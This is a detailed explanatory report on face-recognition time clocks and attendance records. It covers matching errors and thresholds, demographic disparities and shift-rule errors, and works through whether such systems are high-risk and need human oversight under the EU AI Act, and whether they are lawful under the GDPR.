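# Human oversight of AI identity checks and attendance records under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

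## What do automated identity checks and attendance records do, and how do they go wrong?

An automated identity check uses software to verify that a person is who they claim to be, or to work out who they are, usually from a face, fingerprint or voice. Employers use these checks at time clocks, delivery platforms before a courier starts work, universities during online exams, and public bodies before they pay a benefit. Many of these checks also produce an attendance record, which shows when a person was present and may affect their pay, discipline or grades. The EU AI Act classifies some of these systems as high-risk, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. How much an overseer can correct depends on where the errors arise, and they can arise at many points in a single clock-in.

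### One clock-in from start to finish

A hypothetical warehouse has 500 workers. A face terminal checks them when they arrive and when they leave, which makes 1,000 checks a day. All figures for this warehouse, here and below, are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The process begins with enrolment, before the worker's first shift. Someone photographs the worker, and the software finds the face and straightens it. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, called a template, which the system files under the worker's name or staff number. A dim or tilted photograph makes every later comparison harder, and a template filed under the wrong name will keep crediting one worker's hours to another.

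The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large public tests of face recognition. Its slide deck *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes what happens at the terminal. The camera takes a new picture, and a quality check may require another if the face is blurred or half out of the frame. A further step checks for a live person, for instance by prompting them to move, because anyone can copy a picture of a face from social media or a company website, which is much easier than getting a usable fingerprint.

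The software then turns the new picture into a second template, compares the two and produces a similarity score. The score is not a percentage, and its scale differs from product to product, so an overseer who sees only the raw number learns almost nothing from it. Grother shows the scores that four algorithms gave to two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm returned 0.4118, a strong match, while a 2014 algorithm from another company returned 0.562, a failed match.

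The system declares a match when the score is at or above a threshold. According to Grother, the system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy. In the warehouse, the owner is the employer, but the threshold may be a vendor's default that nobody at the site has looked at.

After the match decision, ordinary software handles the rest. The terminal adds the time from its clock, a timekeeping program applies the shift rules (breaks, rounding, minutes of grace), and payroll receives the hours. A failed match means only that two templates did not score high enough, and is no evidence that the worker was absent. But if the designers provided no way to try again or enter the time manually after a failed match, payroll receives a blank for that morning, which looks the same as an absence.

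### What moving the threshold does

The system can fail to recognise the right person (a false rejection) or accept the wrong one (a false acceptance). Test reports give the rates of these errors per comparison, as the false non-match rate and the false match rate.

In one of Grother's illustrations, the best score is 3.142, the runner-up is 2.998 and the threshold is 3.0. If the first score belongs to the right worker and the second to a colleague, raising the threshold to 3.2 would make the terminal reject the right worker, while lowering it to 2.9 would let the colleague pass as well. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one error only by increasing the other. A better camera or a newer algorithm reduces both errors, because it pushes the scores of genuine pairs and of strangers further apart.

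At a 1% false rejection rate, 10 honest checks fail in the warehouse each day, or 220 in a month of 22 working days. These failures are more likely to be concentrated among a few workers than spread evenly, since many of the causes (a bad enrolment photograph, an injury, a camera at the wrong height) affect the same person repeatedly. For example, if 20 workers each fail a quarter of their checks and the other 480 never fail, the total is still 10 a day, but each of those 20 fails about 11 times a month. Repeated causes also make a second try less useful. If two tries were independent, the 1% rate would fall to 0.01%, or one failure every ten days across the whole site, but a worker with a bad enrolment photograph will mostly fail the second time for the same reason as the first.

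False acceptances are harder to count than false rejections because the worker has no reason to complain. An employer who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will therefore hear mostly about false rejections and tend to lower it.

### Verification and identification

In verification, the worker identifies herself by tapping a badge or typing a number, and the system compares her face with the one template on file for her. In identification, she only looks at the camera, and the system searches all 500 templates for a match. The Act also has a narrower category, remote biometric identification, for systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance.

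The difference matters because every extra template is another chance of a false match. Grother gives the standard estimate. If FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison and N the number of templates, a person who is not in the database matches somebody with probability

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At a false match rate of 0.01%, a stranger with a stolen badge passes verification about once in 10,000 tries. Under identification, a stranger who looks into the camera has about a one in 20 chance of matching one of 500 enrolled workers (1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 4.9%). The stranger may be an agency worker whose enrolment never went through, and the false match then records an absent colleague as present. An enrolled worker can also be misidentified. If her own template scores badly one morning, the highest score above the threshold may be someone else's, and her hours are credited to that person.

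To get back to one in 10,000, the employer would need a false match rate of about one in 5 million per comparison, which requires a higher threshold and causes more false rejections. The formula is only an estimate, and Grother notes that the false positive rate of some algorithms stays roughly constant as the database grows. The assumed 0.01% is also lax for a current product. Grother gives the example of a casino that searches its visitors against 500 known cheats at a false match rate of one in a million. This produces one false alarm in 2,000 searches, or five people wrongly flagged a day if the casino has 10,000 daily visitors. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* reports that in NIST's September 2026 search tests, one newcomer missed 0.05% of people in a database of about 640,000, at a setting that limits false positives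 to 0.3% of searches. The 4.9% therefore comes from a loose threshold on a one-to-many search, and an employer can avoid it if someone knows that the setting exists.

### What NIST measures, and what a factory gate adds

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation tests developers' algorithms on large sets of stored photographs that the developers never see. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by a vendor that competes in the tests, summarises NIST's verification results as of 19 October 2026. The last column below applies those results to the warehouse's 1,000 daily checks, from the best developer to the median one.

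| Photographs compared | False non-matches, best developer | False non-matches, median developer | Failures a day in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photograph and staffed border camera | 0.14% | 0.78% | 1 to 8 |
| Two pictures from staffed border cameras | 0.28% | 4.70% | 3 to 47 |
| Staffed border camera and self-service kiosk | 3.34% | 13.17% | 33 to 132 |

Sources differ on the false match rate used for the kiosk row. Neurotechnology gives it as one in 100,000. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, which covers the October and November updates, gives one in a million and lists the leader's error rate as 3.72%. An earlier article from the same outlet had a single algorithm far ahead at 0.53%, but the later ranking does not include it. An error rate between 3% and 4% is a fair estimate for most of the leading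 products.

The conditions of capture matter far more than the choice among top vendors. The kiosk is also the closest of the three to a time clock, since nobody stands by to adjust the camera. Many faces appear at a steep downward angle, and some are partly cut off. The 1% error rate assumed for the warehouse is therefore too low if the terminal performs like a border kiosk and too high if it performs like a staffed desk. A weak product, however, does badly even on good photographs. From 30 November 2026, NIST requires newcomers to its search tests to have an algorithm that misses no more than 2.5% on the visa and border pictures. Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* estimates that about three in ten of the algorithms with a result on that test fall short.

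A real gate can perform better or worse than the kiosk figures. The employer can improve results by enrolling workers on the same terminal they will use every day, replacing bad photographs, allowing several tries, and accepting a looser threshold than a border force would. But Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions, such as pose, light and sharpness, within which face recognition should work. At a loading bay at six in the morning, low sun behind the worker, a hood, a dust mask, or a camera fixed at one height for everyone can easily put an image outside that range. Turning the head away raises both kinds of error, and very low resolution can make strangers look alike to the software. Old software is also a risk, as the failed 2014 match shows. NIST evaluates attack detection separately, so its verification figures don't count live workers whom that step wrongly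 refuses. None of these findings gives the error rate at a particular gate, so the employer has to measure it.

### Who the errors fall on

False rejections and false matches differ between groups for different reasons. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false rejections depend heavily on how the photo is taken. Poor lighting under-exposes dark skin or over-exposes fair skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. An employer can fix much of this with a lamp and a movable mount. False matches differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. NIST names under-representation of a group in the training images as one possible cause.

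False match rates differ widely between groups. Grother reports results for one 2023 algorithm at a single threshold, which NIST set to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women of 20 or younger, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) analyses NIST's September results for many algorithms. West Africans were the worst-affected regional group for 97.3% of them, women were worse affected than men for 98.8%, and people aged 65 to 99 were the worst-affected age group for 98.2%. The size of the gap varies considerably by product. On the Gini coefficient, where 0 would mean equal rates for all groups, the median algorithm scored 0.62 and the most even one 0.25. SenseTime's latest algorithm,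 which leads the kiosk test in the November account, scored 0.73.

These figures mostly describe the risk that a colleague will pass as a worker, or that her clock-in will go on a colleague's record. They do not measure how often the terminal rejects her. One-to-many search widens the gap between groups when the database holds many people from the group with the higher false match rate. Grother gives the example of a database of 100,000 people, where 20,000 belong to a group with a false match rate of one in 100,000 and the rest to a group with a rate of one in 10 million. After 1,000 searches from each group, the smaller group has 200 false positives and the larger has 8.

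### Errors that have nothing to do with faces

Attendance records can be wrong even when the matcher makes no mistakes. Suppose the terminal's clock runs seven minutes fast and the employer docks 15 minutes' pay from anyone who arrives after 06:00. A worker who arrives at 05:56 is recorded as arriving at 06:03 and loses 15 minutes' pay. If 200 workers arrive in the last few minutes before 06:00 and are docked this way, together they lose 50 hours' pay in one morning, much more than they would lose from 10 false rejections.

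A terminal that loses its connection may store its entries and send them later, but it may also drop them, send them twice, or stamp them with the time of the upload. Shift rules can also produce errors. Software that splits night shifts at midnight can record one shift as two short days, a swap that nobody entered in the rota can cause a worker who arrived on time to be marked absent, and an automatic lunch deduction takes half an hour from someone who worked through lunch. In all these cases, the system log (the automatic record of what the software did) can show a correct identity match, so an overseer who checks only the match will confirm a wrong attendance record.

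Many employers buy face terminals to stop one worker clocking in for another, which takes no skill when the only check is a badge or a PIN. A face check makes it harder, but a colleague can still get through if the system falsely accepts their face, if a photograph passes the live-person test, or if they use the PIN that the employer keeps for days when the camera fails. Even a genuine match proves only that the worker was at the terminal at that moment.

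### The AI Act and its dates

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) divides its duties mainly between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the warehouse, the terminal's maker is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education and employment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, explain that high-risk does not mean prohibited, and that a provider cannot take a system out of the class simply by requiring a human to be involved.

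The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. The Commission had proposed tying the date to the arrival of the standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems already on the market before December 2027 must comply only if their design changes significantly after that, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private warehouse that installs a terminal in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change its design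 could use it for years without Article 14 applying.

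## Does Article 14 apply to an identity check or an attendance system?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so the warehouse has to know whether its face terminal is high-risk before it plans human oversight. That depends more on how the terminal is used than on its camera or matching software. The same terminal can open a door, record hours or supply evidence for a dismissal, and the AI Act treats these uses differently.

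An AI system can be high-risk either because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, which will rarely matter for a time clock, or because it falls under Annex III. For Annex III, the provider must determine whether its product is an AI system, whether the annex lists the intended use, and whether the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. The provider decides this itself before the first sale, but the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can overrule it.

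### The guidelines are still a draft

Most of the detail on particular products comes from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The Act had set a deadline of 2 February, according to Arendt's *AI Act*, a law firm's calendar of the Act's dates. The consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. That text had not appeared by early December 2026, so the passages discussed below come from the May draft and could still change.

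The final guidelines will not be binding either. The European Commission notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects the authorities to start from the guidelines, and a provider that departs from them will need to document its reasons.

### What the provider sells the system for

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A neural network that matches faces easily fits this definition. A PIN clock and a payroll program that only applies fixed shift rules probably don't. But ordinary software can do more damage than the face matcher, as the warehouse's fast clock and 15-minute deduction showed. That software may still count as part of the AI system, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, draws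 it widely. An example in its *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025) treats the cameras, the matching model and the recording of entries and exits as a single system.

The next test is the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, as presented in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission gives no weight to terms of service that rule out high-risk uses if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. So a provider whose contract forbids performance monitoring, but whose website offers managers a ranking of late arrivals, is selling a high-risk system. The Commission will also treat a high-risk use as intended if the provider presents the product as suitable for almost anything and that use is feasible and foreseeable.

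An employer may also become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 if it changes a system's purpose after buying it, for example by using the entry log of a face-recognition door lock to track lateness. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's commentary, being a provider involves a risk assessment for the specific product, detailed technical documentation, a declaration of conformity, a CE mark and registration in an EU database. Documentation is much harder to write for a finished product, and an employer that only bought the lock may not have the information. The employer also cannot rely on technical standards yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published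 by then.

### Remote identification and the cameras people walk up to

Point 1(a) of Annex III covers remote biometric identification but expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is verification. Under the Act's definition, a remote biometric identification system must identify people without their active involvement, use their biometric data, and compare that data with a reference database. A system that does not meet all three conditions falls outside point 1(a).

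The European Commission describes verification more narrowly than the usual one-to-one test. In paragraph 136 of the draft, the reference data is stored on the person's phone, passport or ID card, or in an encrypted database to which only that person holds the key. A typical time clock keeps all 500 templates on the employer's server. On a literal reading, the warehouse's badge-and-face check does not fit this description, even though it compares one face with one template.

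The check stays outside point 1(a) anyway, because the worker takes an active part in it. The Commission requires people to consciously present themselves to a sensor whose position encourages them to take part, so telling them about a camera is not enough. A face camera at a power plant's entrance meets this condition, even though the software compares each face with those of everyone allowed in, and so does a stadium gate that checks visitors against a list of banned fans. Cameras on the walls or ceiling of a metro station do not meet it.

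One-to-many search therefore does not by itself make a system high-risk, although it is more likely than verification to credit hours to the wrong person. The Commission repeats the Act's reasoning that checks such as verification have a minor effect on fundamental rights compared with systems that can scan large numbers of people without their involvement. That reasoning concerns surveillance and has little to do with whether workers are paid for the hours they worked.

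The Commission's "smart corridor" example is hard to reconcile with its own rule. Cameras capture faces from several angles while registered visitors walk through without stopping. The Commission treats registration as active participation, though visitors do nothing during the check except walk. A provider could cite this example for a corridor at a staff entrance. But the Commission adds that such systems serve solely to give access, so the example offers little support for a corridor that also records working hours.

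The exclusion for verification applies only to point 1(a). A delivery platform that makes couriers take a selfie before each shift is verifying them, so point 1(a) does not cover the check. If the platform then locks out couriers who fail, point 4(b) on employment may cover the system, because the Commission treats the definitive suspension of a platform account as termination. The Commission adds that long or frequent suspensions may have similar effects.

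### When attendance becomes monitoring

Point 4(b) covers AI used for decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination. It also covers AI that allocates tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission applies all of point 4(b) to self-employed platform workers as well as employees.

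Whether an attendance system is high-risk depends heavily on how "and" is read in the Act's phrase "monitor and evaluate". In paragraph 274, the Commission reads the two verbs as alternatives, so systematic monitoring is enough, even if the software scores nobody and no pay depends on it. In paragraph 276, it counts punctuality as behaviour, along with adherence to workplace rules. A court could still require both monitoring and evaluation, in which case a clock that records arrivals without evaluating anyone would be much less likely to count as high-risk.

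The Commission says in paragraph 277 that a system does not monitor or evaluate workers if the employer uses it exclusively to meet an external legal duty. Its example is a log of transactions that financial market rules require. The same paragraph also excludes systems that serve only medical or safety purposes, or only protect company property. An employer would have a weak argument for applying the property exclusion to a terminal meant to stop colleagues clocking in for each other. False hours cost the company money, but the terminal would also check whether staff follow the clocking-in rules, which is behaviour in the Commission's sense.

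Who receives an alert also matters. The Commission leaves out systems that support workers in their tasks without pressing them to be more productive, as long as the software alerts only the worker. A terminal that reminds a worker on her own phone that she forgot to clock out would fit that description, but not if it also sends the reminder to her shift manager.

The Commission defines a decision as any act or omission by the employer that materially affects the worker's contractual position, including terms such as pay, working time, leave and rest. Minor adjustments, such as the timing of a lunch break within a shift, don't count. A system can be in scope even when a manager formally makes the decision, if the manager relies significantly on its output. If a failed match leaves a blank in payroll and the worker isn't paid for the morning, that looks like an omission that affects pay under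 this definition, but none of the Commission's examples under point 4(b) covers that case.

### The exemption in Article 6(3) and how a system loses it

A system on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for a later assessment. The rationale for this exemption is that such a system does not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because the exemption removes rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

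In one of the Commission's examples, a manufacturer uses AI to collect monthly attendance records from its timekeeping application and send them to managers as reports and dashboards. The Commission places this tool within point 4(b) but exempts it because it performs only a preparatory task. The Commission stresses that employees entered the information themselves, and that the tool does not monitor attendance, produce scores, make recommendations or flag anyone. It is unclear why a tool that doesn't monitor anybody would fall under point 4(b) at all. The example offers limited help with a face clock, because a face clock creates the attendance records itself.

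Another example, closer to an identity check, is recruitment software that looks up applicants in an official register, such as a bar association's, returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and passes any problem to a person. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task. A face clock works in much the same way if it returns a match or no match and sends every failure to someone who can enter the time by hand. A clock that records a blank instead is not comparable, because it determines the result without a person reviewing the failure.

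Profiling always removes the exemption. The term comes from the EU's data protection law and means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour, location or movements. The Commission looks for some prediction, assessment or judgement. Recording that a worker arrived at 06:03 involves none of these, but labelling her unreliable after five late arrivals is clearly a judgement. A flag that reads only "three minutes late" is a less clear case. A vendor could argue that the software only subtracts one time from another, but a flag sent to a manager marks the worker as having broken a rule, so a cautious provider should assume it is profiling.

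A provider also cannot keep the exemption by splitting a product into harmless parts. In paragraph 75, the Commission treats several AI systems as one when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A matcher that would qualify for the exemption on its own loses it when its output feeds a high-risk scheduler. A function can keep the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and feeds nothing into the decision.

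Under paragraphs 70 and 71, putting a person in the loop also does not change the system's intended purpose, so its classification stays the same even if a supervisor approves every lateness warning. The human role can serve only as evidence of the software's task, for example by showing that the software does something narrow and a person does the rest.

### Exams and public benefits

In education, point 3(d) of Annex III covers AI that detects prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission places exam identity checks within this point but exempts them as procedural, because the software only confirms the candidate's identity and a human proctor decides whether the student may continue and whether to impose a sanction. The exemption is consistent with the rule about human involvement because it depends on how little the software decides. The Commission's reasoning no longer applies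 if the software itself locks out a student whose face does not match. A university would probably also lose the exemption if the identity check is part of a product that detects cheating, since the Commission would then assess the two together.

Annex III does not mention ordinary class attendance among its four education uses, so a tablet at the classroom door that students walk up to is likely not high-risk. But a camera that takes the register by recognising students at their desks is probably remote identification under point 1(a), which would make it high-risk regardless of the education uses.

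For public benefits, point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential support. An identity check that only lets a claimant log in does none of these things. But if a pension office requires an annual face check and its software stops the payments of anyone who fails, the software revokes or at least suspends a benefit, so point 5(a) probably applies. The same goes for a system that cuts unemployment benefit when the attendance record of a training course shows an absence.

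### Five configurations

The table applies the draft to five ways an employer might set up face recognition. Each row assumes that the provider sells the product for the use described.

| Configuration | Likely class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Door lock that opens for enrolled staff | Not high-risk | It only controls access, and workers present themselves to the camera |
| Face clock that only records hours | Probably not high-risk, but open to dispute | Nobody uses the record to judge punctuality |
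| Face clock that flags lateness to managers | High-risk | It monitors behaviour |
| Face clock that feeds shift allocation or dismissal | High-risk, with no exemption | Its output influences decisions about individual workers |
| Ceiling cameras that record presence | High-risk | They identify people who take no active part |

The door lock is the easiest to classify, since the European Commission lists access to secure areas in office buildings as an example outside point 1(a), and AESIA takes the same view of face recognition used only to let staff into the company. The risk is that a manager starts comparing the entry times in the lock's log with the rota, because the employer is then using the lock for something other than access.

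For the lateness flag, the provider's best argument is that the software only does arithmetic. This argument is weak under point 4(b), because the Commission considers whether the system monitors punctuality, not how sophisticated its method is. A provider that wants to stay outside the high-risk class could send the reminder only to the worker.

The Commission describes a scheduler in a retail or logistics company that ranks workers by signals such as punctuality, no-shows and declined shifts, and gives those at the bottom fewer or less important shifts. The Commission rules out the exemption here because the ranking affects pay and possibly progression. A face clock that supplies the punctuality data contributes to the decision about shifts. A clock that supplies only a record of who is in the building is easier to defend, since the Commission excludes allocation by neutral facts such as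 availability, location or a forklift permit. If the clock and the scheduler come from different vendors, it is less clear who becomes the provider of the combined system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

Ceiling cameras that identify people remotely also require stricter oversight. Article 14(5) forbids the employer to act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and AESIA (2025) applies this requirement to biometric attendance in its logging guide for high-risk systems. If the warehouse replaced its terminal with ceiling cameras and paid staff by the results, its 1,000 daily identifications would need 2,000 human confirmations. At ten seconds each, these would take more than five and a half hours a day, which would remove much of the reason for buying the cameras. The requirement doesn't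 apply to cameras that only count people without recognising anyone, because that is not biometric identification.

### The face clock that only records hours

The plain face clock is the disputed case, and probably the most common one. One argument for treating it as high-risk is that the exclusion for verification covers only systems whose sole purpose is to confirm identity, and a clock also records time. AESIA reasons this way about its own example, a biometric attendance system, which it classifies as high-risk under point 1(a) because the system is used to control the time worked and so identification is not its only purpose.

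But in AESIA's example, cameras or sensors record employees as they come and go, without their active participation. This is closer to the ceiling cameras than to a terminal where workers stop and face the lens, so the example does not prove that every biometric time clock is high-risk. Even if the clock's second purpose means it no longer qualifies for the verification exclusion, the clock does not identify anyone without their involvement, so it does not meet the definition of remote identification. AESIA's guide is also non-binding and dates from December 2025, five months before the Commission's draft, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the 2026 amendments to the Act.

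Point 4(b) provides a better argument that Article 14 applies. The clock systematically records when each worker arrives, the European Commission treats punctuality as behaviour, and point 4(b) covers monitoring even without evaluation. A manager can see from a list of times who was late, even if the software doesn't flag it. The recorded hours also determine pay, which is one of the terms of the working relationship.

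The answer depends on the exclusion for systems that serve only a legal duty. EU employers must be able to record working time, though data protection law determines whether they may use biometrics to do it. Most employers also calculate pay from the same hours. The exclusion can still apply, because the Commission's condition is that the employer does not also use the system to monitor or evaluate performance or behaviour, and paying people for the hours they worked is hard to describe as either. However, the warehouse's current shift rule penalises lateness by docking 15 minutes for a three-minute delay, so its clock does more than record hours.

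The exclusion is also hard to apply because it refers to how employers use a system, while classification depends on what the provider intends, and a provider sells the same terminal to many employers. If the provider advertises lateness reports in its brochure, the intended purpose includes them, and it is unclear whether an employer changes the product's class by switching them off.

Under the current draft, a face clock is probably not high-risk if workers knowingly use it, the provider markets it only for recording hours, and the employer uses the records only to meet its legal duty and to pay for time worked. This reading is uncertain because it depends on one paragraph of a non-binding draft, and that paragraph's only example comes from financial regulation. A provider that doubts this reading can claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks as a fallback, and its case for the exemption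 will be much stronger if a person deals with failed matches before they reach payroll.

### What applies outside the class

A system can be outside the high-risk class because Annex III does not list its use, or because its provider claims the exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before the sale, including why the system does not perform profiling, and must register the system in the EU database. The European Commission encourages deployers to look up the entry. An employer that finds no entry should ask the vendor whether it considers the product to be outside Annex III altogether, and get the reasons in writing. A market surveillance authority that disagrees with the classification can order the provider to comply, and can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

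In both cases, Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems do not apply. The AI Act does not oblige the employer to appoint an overseer or keep system logs, even though a false rejection at an exempt terminal can cost a worker as much pay as one at a high-risk terminal. Data protection law still applies, as does the EU's Platform Work Directive where a platform is involved. The Act also allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers stronger protection against their employers' use of AI. A union can therefore bargain for a person to review every failed clock-in, whether or not the terminal is high-risk.

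## When is biometric attendance recording lawful at all?

Complying with the AI Act does not make biometric attendance recording lawful, even if the employer appoints a good overseer. Recital 63 of the Act states that classifying a system as high-risk does not mean its use is lawful under other EU law. For attendance systems, the most important other law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies to every biometric clock, whether or not it is high-risk.

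### The prohibition in Article 9

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The organisation also needs an ordinary legal basis under Article 6, such as a legal obligation. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (a separate body from AESIA), applied these rules to time clocks in its *Guidelines Clocking and Attendance Control Processing Using Biometric Systems* (2023). The guidelines note that the exceptions do not include legitimate interest or the performance of a contract, which companies often rely on for less sensitive data.

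The prohibition covers the template that software makes from a photograph in a personnel file, even if nobody could rebuild the face from it, but not the photograph by itself. It applies to verification as well as identification, so the warehouse's badge-and-face check is subject to Article 9. The AEPD used to treat verification as exempt, but changed its view in 2023 because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, had taken the opposite position.

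Employers can realistically rely on two exceptions in the GDPR. Article 9(2)(b) allows processing that is necessary to meet obligations or exercise rights under employment law, if EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises it and provides safeguards. Article 9(2)(a) allows processing with the person's explicit consent.

### The duty to record working time

An employer might argue that its legal duty to record hours authorises the face clock. In case C-55/18, a federation of the Spanish union CCOO sued Deutsche Bank's Spanish company to make it record its staff's daily hours. The bank argued that Spanish law required it to record only overtime. The Spanish court told the EU's judges that 53.7% of overtime hours in Spain went unrecorded. According to the press release on the judgment, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States must require employers to set up a system*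 (2019), member states must make employers set up an "objective, reliable and accessible system" that measures each worker's daily working time. The Court reasoned that without such a system, workers can hardly prove that they worked too long.

But the Court left the form of the system to the member states, which may take into account the sector and the size of the company. Devereux Chambers' *Confederacion Sindical de Comisiones Obreras (CCOO) v Deutsche Bank SAE* reports that the Advocate General, whose opinion the Court followed, wrote of measuring working time "in some way or other". A card reader or a signed sheet can do that. An employer could fairly argue that a face clock is more reliable against false hours, because a colleague can borrow a card. However, a face clock that leaves a blank in the record after wrongly rejecting a worker is also unreliable, and that error harms the worker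 whom the ruling was meant to protect.

Spain had introduced its own duty two months before the judgment. Employers must record when each worker starts and finishes every day and keep the records for four years. The AEPD concluded in 2023 that this law could not authorise biometrics because it does not mention them, and a law that restricts a fundamental right has to specify the restriction. According to OKDiario's *Fichar con la huella o la cara*, a news article on the AEPD's new guide of 3 December 2026, the authority still holds this view and would welcome a law that regulates biometrics at work. A collective agreement could also authorise biometrics, but only if it does so expressly. Other member states may have more specific laws, so the same terminal can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

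### Why employees' consent is rarely free

Consent counts under the GDPR only if the person gives it freely. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, which the AEPD quotes at length, the EDPB considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. It accepts employees' consent only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse effect at all. A consent form that new workers sign on their first day does not meet that standard if they have to use the biometric terminal to get paid.

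In 2023 the AEPD went further and ruled out consent for time clocks almost entirely. It argued that because workers have to record their hours, their consent to a face check is freely given, and therefore valid, only if the employer offers an equivalent way to clock in. But an equivalent, less intrusive method would make the face check unnecessary, and the GDPR permits only necessary processing.

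The weak point in this argument is that an alternative can give workers a real choice without working as well as the face check. El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* explains that, under the new guide, the existence of a card or code no longer by itself makes a biometric system unnecessary. The employer must investigate and document whether a less intrusive method would serve the same purpose equally well. The alternative for workers who refuse must be real but need not be identical. OKDiario adds that the employer must be able to prove that the choice is genuine, and that workers must suffer no disadvantage if they refuse or later withdraw consent.

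This makes consent an option again for Spanish employers, but a face check based on consent is of limited use against fraud. Suppose the warehouse offers cards to everyone who declines the face check. Two colleagues who plan to clock in for each other will choose cards. If the employer posts a supervisor at the card reader to stop them, the cards may work as well as the face check, which is then hard to justify as necessary. Consent fits better where the workers who choose the face check benefit from it, for instance by no longer having to carry a badge, but that is a minor benefit to set against the processing of sensitive data.

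### Fraud, security and speed

An employer with a valid exception still has to pass three tests. The system must be able to achieve its purpose (suitability), there must be no less intrusive method that would achieve it equally well (necessity), and the benefits must outweigh the harm to the people concerned (proportionality in the strict sense). The terminal's error rates are relevant to suitability, and the AEPD asks employers to set performance targets and to check whether the system works worse for groups such as older or disabled people.

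Employers' best argument is that biometrics stop colleagues clocking in for each other. The law firm ECIJA (2025) points out that the AEPD, in a report on access to premises of Spain's Guardia Civil police, repeatedly accepted that biometrics prevent impersonation more effectively than cards, passwords or manual registers. However, the AEPD also requires in that report an impact assessment to justify the need for biometrics, and says that not every public building automatically has that need. Keeping intruders out of police premises is also a more important purpose than preventing a few false clock-ins.

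In 2023 the AEPD answered the employers by pointing out that Spain's largest car factory once recorded the hours of more than 30,000 workers without biometrics, and that automatic time clocks have existed since 1890. This shows that a large employer can record hours by other means, but it doesn't show that no workers cheated.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gave a better answer in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure and associated trusts to stop using face and fingerprint recognition to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. Serco argued that some staff had abused the earlier sign-in sheets and cards. The regulator found no evidence of widespread abuse and no explanation of why the company could not discipline the people responsible. It also objected that the company had offered staff no clear way to opt out. On this reasoning, the warehouse would need to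 count its cases of fraud and try ordinary remedies before it bought a face terminal.

Speed is a weaker argument. If a face check takes three seconds less than a card, the warehouse's 1,000 daily checks save 50 minutes a day in total, or six seconds per worker. The AEPD cites an older opinion in which the EU's data protection authorities stated that slight savings or added comfort do not justify the loss of privacy. In 2019, Sweden's authority fined the school board of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for a three-week trial in which cameras registered 22 pupils as they entered a classroom. The board wanted to save teachers' time and had obtained consent, but the authority held that the pupils depended on the school too much to consent freely, and that the school could take attendance in less intrusive ways.

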